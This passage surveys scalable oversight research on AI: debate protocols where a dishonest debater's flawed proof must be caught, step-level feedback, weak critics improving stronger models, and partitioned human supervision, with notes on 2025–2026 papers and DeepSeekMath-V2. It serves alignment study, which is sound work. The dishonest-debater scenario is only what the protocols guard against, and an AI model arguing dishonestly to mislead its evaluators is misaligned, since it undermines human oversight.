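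If Alice's argument is instead a proof that depends on 99 lemmas, and Bob doesn't know which one is false, his chance of picking it is 1 in 99 at each level and about one in a million over three levels, so sampling is no better than checking everything. Li and colleagues let Bob reject an argument that is this sensitive to small errors. They also proved that if every way Alice could split the claim is at least this sensitive, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can find the flaw with substantially fewer judgements. Their protocol handles the same class of problems as the one by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, but it makes honest play the best strategy whatever the other debater does.

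Debate thus moves the work of finding a proof to a trained model, but a prose proof can still take a lot of work to check. Feedback on individual steps removes the need to search for a flaw, because an evaluator judges every step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers the results in mathematics favourable to this method when each step has an answer that can be verified separately. For open-ended work, where such answers are often missing, the paper considers it too early to rank the method against debate.

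Evaluators can also contribute criticism rather than a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answer and the stronger model revises it. This improved the stronger model's answers, and training the stronger model on the results improved it too. The critic can misjudge whether an answer is correct and still say something useful, and the stronger model finds the better answer.

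*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the evaluation by expertise but doesn't divide the task. A specialist who can't identify the right answer may still rule out an option in her own field, and training can combine many of these partial judgements. This suits multiple-choice questions better than proofs, which don't come with a fixed list of options.

Training on verdicts is the closest of these methods to current practice in mathematics. DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained this way, but the models that judged its proofs read them whole, so the system pairs an undivided proposer with a mostly undivided evaluator.
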